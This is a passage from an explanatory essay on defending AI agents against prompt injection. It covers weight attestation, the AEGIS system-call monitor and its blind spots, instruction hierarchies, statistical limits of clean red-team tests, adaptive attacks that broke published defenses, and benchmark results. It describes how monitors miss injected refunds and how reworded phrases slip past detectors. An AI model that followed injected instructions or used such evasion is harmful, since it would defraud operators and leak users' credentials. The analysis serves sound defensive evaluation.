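If someone replaces the model with a cheaper one or edits the host's code, the value no longer matches. This helps protect against a dishonest operator or an intruder. It doesn't protect the refund, because reading the customer's email changes neither the code nor the weights. A's machine passes the check both before the email arrives and while A is requesting $120.

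Attestation certifies only a model's identity, but it can make evidence about the model's conduct more useful. If testers record the hash of the weights they tested, B can use attestation to confirm that they tested the same model it is dealing with.

### What "behavioral attestation" measures

*Attestation is All You Need*, a November 2026 proposal by Li and colleagues, extends the term "attestation" to cover conduct. It describes AEGIS, a system for agents on scientific computing clusters. AEGIS monitors six kinds of system call, which are requests a program makes to the operating system: opening files, reading, writing, connecting to a network address, sending data and starting another program.

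Every second, software on the machine signs a record of this activity and sends it to a central verifier. The verifier compares the record with a profile of the agent's job, which lists permitted files, network addresses, programs and data volumes. It also looks for pairs of agents that may be passing data through a shared file. Depending on how severe a violation is, AEGIS can slow the job, cut off its access to shared files, suspend it, or end it and revoke its credentials.

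None of these measurements concerns the model's reasoning or the meaning of its messages. AEGIS resembles a reference monitor but acts after a violation instead of before it. In the researchers' tests on real hardware, it detected four kinds of attack in all three trials of each, with a median delay of about half a second. The agent had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes by then, which is enough for a password or an access token.

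Despite its name, the proposal is more useful for securing a cluster than for learning about the model. It would catch the agent described earlier that reads files from its user's other two projects, if the profile excludes those projects. It wouldn't catch the injected refund, because a request for $120 opens the same connection as a request for $40 and is only about one character longer. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is only as strong as the profile, and they recommend that a person review it where security matters most. A user can write the profile, start from a template or have a language model infer it from the job description.

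The claim that the rules can't be evaded also needs qualifying. In a controlled experiment, the rules missed one of the four attacks unless the researchers switched on an extra layer that recognizes known injection phrases. That layer is off by default, and an attacker could evade it by rewording a phrase.

### How developers train models to rank instructions

Developers can also try to improve the model's conduct. The usual approach, often called an instruction hierarchy, ranks instructions by source. The developer's standing instructions come first, then the user's requests, then anything in a web page, email or tool result. Developers collect or generate conversations in which a lower-ranked source contradicts a higher one, then train the model to follow the higher one. They also include harmless requests from lower-ranked sources so that the model doesn't learn to ignore everything in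 an email, which would make it a poor email assistant.

The ranking is a learned tendency, and it works better for some kinds of conflict than for others. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports figures that OpenAI published on October 7. GPT-6 Sol scored 99.99 percent for robustness against direct attempts to override its instructions, but 97.13 percent against injections in outside content, which agents read constantly. Its failure rate was therefore almost 300 times as high for injections in outside content.

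Ranking also doesn't help against false statements, since an email that gives the balance due as $120 contradicts nobody's orders.

### What a clean test establishes

Suppose testers run 1,000 independent attacks on A and none succeeds. If the true success rate is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the highest rate that the test can't rule out with 95 percent confidence:

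p = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003

A common shortcut puts the upper bound on the hijack rate at 3/n after n clean trials. For the 1,000 trials here, that is about 0.3 percent, so if an agent handles 100,000 tasks a day and every one carries an attack like those in the test, the operator can't rule out about 300 hijacks a day. At $160 each, the most that B's approval lets A overpay, those hijacks would cost $48,000 a day. Lowering the bound to one hijack a day would take about 300,000 clean trials. If only one task in a thousand carries an attack, the bound from the original 1,000 trials is about one hijack every three days.

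Real tests rarely contain that many independent trials. Running 40 scenarios 25 times each also produces 1,000 results, but a model that withstands an attack once will probably withstand it again. In the worst case, the test contains only 40 independent trials and the bound is about 7 percent. The same calculation applies to the AEGIS study, which reported no false alarms in 42 harmless actions. Even if those actions were a fair sample of ordinary jobs, the true rate of false alarms could still be about 7 percent.

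The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, in 129 browser scenarios. If those scenarios were a random sample, attacks could succeed in up to 2.3 percent of similar ones. Software outside the model may also account for much of the result. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, notes that browser attacks developed against an older model still work on newer ones when extra safeguards are off.

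### Why the bound fails against an attacker who adapts

The calculation assumes that future attacks come from the same distribution as the test attacks. But the test estimates the average chance of success over the texts the testers tried, while an attacker looks for the text most likely to succeed. If one wording in a million always works, a test of 1,000 random wordings has a 99.9 percent chance of missing it, but an attacker who finds it can use it repeatedly.

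*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, October 2025) is the best-known demonstration. It tested 12 published defenses, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers designed an attack for each defense, using automated search, reinforcement learning and a contest with more than 500 people. They broke all 12, most with success rates above 90 percent.

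Two of these defenses were meant to make the user's request stand out from the surrounding text. Standard attacks on them succeeded as little as 1 percent of the time, but adapted attacks succeeded more than 95 percent of the time. Three other defenses, which trained the model on examples of attacks to help it resist new ones, also failed.

The models tested are now old, and Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers large computing budgets to learn whether a defense could be broken at all, not how much effort that would take. The paper's lesson about measurement has held up better than the rates it reported, and Anthropic now cites it as a reason to distrust fixed sets of attacks.

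Anthropic's own results show a similar pattern. In February 2026, VentureBeat reported that all 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment had failed. Seven months later, an automated attacker with 200 attempts per scenario succeeded against the newer Fable 5.1 in 31 of 40 coding scenarios. A stronger attacker is a more likely explanation than a weaker model, but the published figures aren't enough to confirm this.

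### Results for recent models

That attacker is Shade, a tool from the security company Gray Swan. The company also runs a benchmark of 1,804 fixed attacks, which it selected from public competitions because they worked on many models. The table shows the September system card's results for both tests. The benchmark percentages are the chance that an attacker succeeds at least once in the stated number of attempts.

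| Test | Model | Attempts | Injection safeguards | Attacker's success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark: coding, tools and computer use | Claude Fable 5.1 | 1 | None | 0.1% |
| Same | Claude Fable 5.1 | 15 | None | 1.0% |
| Same | Claude Opus 5 | 15 | None | 4.8% |
| Same | Gemini 3.7 Flash (Google) | 15 | Any in Google's public service | 9.2% |
| Shade: coding | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | None | 31 of 40 scenarios |
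| Same | Claude Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | Probes | 18 of 40 scenarios |
| Same | Claude Opus 5 (with extended reasoning) | 200 per scenario | None | 27 of 40 scenarios |
| Same | Claude Opus 5 (with extended reasoning) | 200 per scenario | Probes | 11 of 40 scenarios |

The probes check tool results for injected instructions before the model acts on them. They help considerably, but the attacker still succeeded in almost half of the scenarios against Fable 5.1.

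Claude Fable 5.1 does better than Claude Opus 5 on the fixed attacks but worse against Shade. Without probes, 9.26 percent of Shade's individual attempts on Fable 5.1 succeeded, compared with 2.68 percent on Opus 5 and 0.3 percent on the smaller Claude Sonnet 5. An operator who chose a model from the fixed-attack benchmark alone might pick the wrong one for a coding agent that faces a persistent attacker.

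Shade's results could overstate or understate the risk from a real attacker. Gray Swan let its attacker practice on the same 40 scenarios used in the test, an advantage that a real attacker would usually lack. But the attacker practiced against earlier Claude models, and Anthropic reports that Gray Swan then ran it unchanged on the new ones. An attacker that practiced on Fable 5.1 itself might do better.

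Even results on the same benchmark can be hard to compare over time. In July, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and 2.8 percent for Claude Fable 5. In September, after Gray Swan added new scenarios and attacks, the rates were 4.8 and 6.5 percent. The September test also included safety filters that pass some requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. About half of Fable 5.1's coding runs ended up with Opus 4.8, so its coding score is partly a result for the older model. This seems to have made little difference, since attacks succeeded in about 0.06 percent of those runs and 0.07 percent of the others.

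OpenAI's 97.13 percent for GPT-6 Sol isn't comparable with the figures in the table. It implies a failure rate of 2.87 percent on OpenAI's own test, which can't be converted into the chance that an attack succeeds within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's. Gray Swan also tested other companies' models through their public services, which may include safeguards that it couldn't see or switch off.

AI companies replace models faster than anyone can build up a record of testing them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the successor to Fable 5.1 on November 9, and OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) followed on November 17. New weights have to be tested separately, because the bound from testing the old weights doesn't apply to them.

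### Whether falling rates are enough

Some developers think the problem is becoming manageable. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's Boris Cherny, who called Opus 5 "very hard to prompt inject successfully". Cherny works for the company that sells the model, but Gray Swan's results also support his claim. In the July version of the benchmark, the attack success rate after 15 attempts fell from 5.5 percent for Opus 4.8 to 2.0 percent for Opus 5. Supporters add that real attackers don't know exactly what they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Anthropic also combines probes on incoming text with a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both.

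Others hold that any success rate above zero is unacceptable when an attacker can retry. If attempts are independent, an attack with a 0.1 percent success rate has a 63 percent chance of working at least once when sent to 1,000 inboxes. Combining safeguards helps less if the attacker can write one text that gets past all of them. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

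The failure rate after repeated attacks can't always be calculated from the rate for a single attack. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives that older model's failure rate as 4.7 percent after one strong attack, 33.6 percent after ten and 63 percent after 100. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, the last figure would be over 99 percent. Some scenarios evidently resist almost every attempt while others fail quickly, and an operator can't tell from an average rate which kind their own deployment is.

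Much of the disagreement is really about different deployments. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds, g the attacker's gain from a success and k the cost of an attempt, including the risk of getting caught. Retrying pays when

p · g > k

If p is 0.1 percent, a customer who tries to inject an $80 refund gains an average of 8 cents per attempt. Each attempt also requires a real order and a customer account that the shop can close, so few people would bother. At the same rate, a thief who tries to steal a release credential worth $1 million to them gains an average of $1,000 per attempt. These figures are invented, but they show why the same failure rate can be tolerable for a refund agent and far too high for an agent that handles a software project's releases.

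The first view therefore suits agents whose mistakes are small, visible and reversible, such as one that drafts replies for a person to send or pays refunds under a low limit. An operator can measure the losses, budget for them and tighten the limits if they grow. The second suits agents for which one failure can cause serious harm, such as those that can publish software, transfer large sums or disclose medical records. Even if these agents fail less often, operators still need to remove the permission or have ordinary code check each action.
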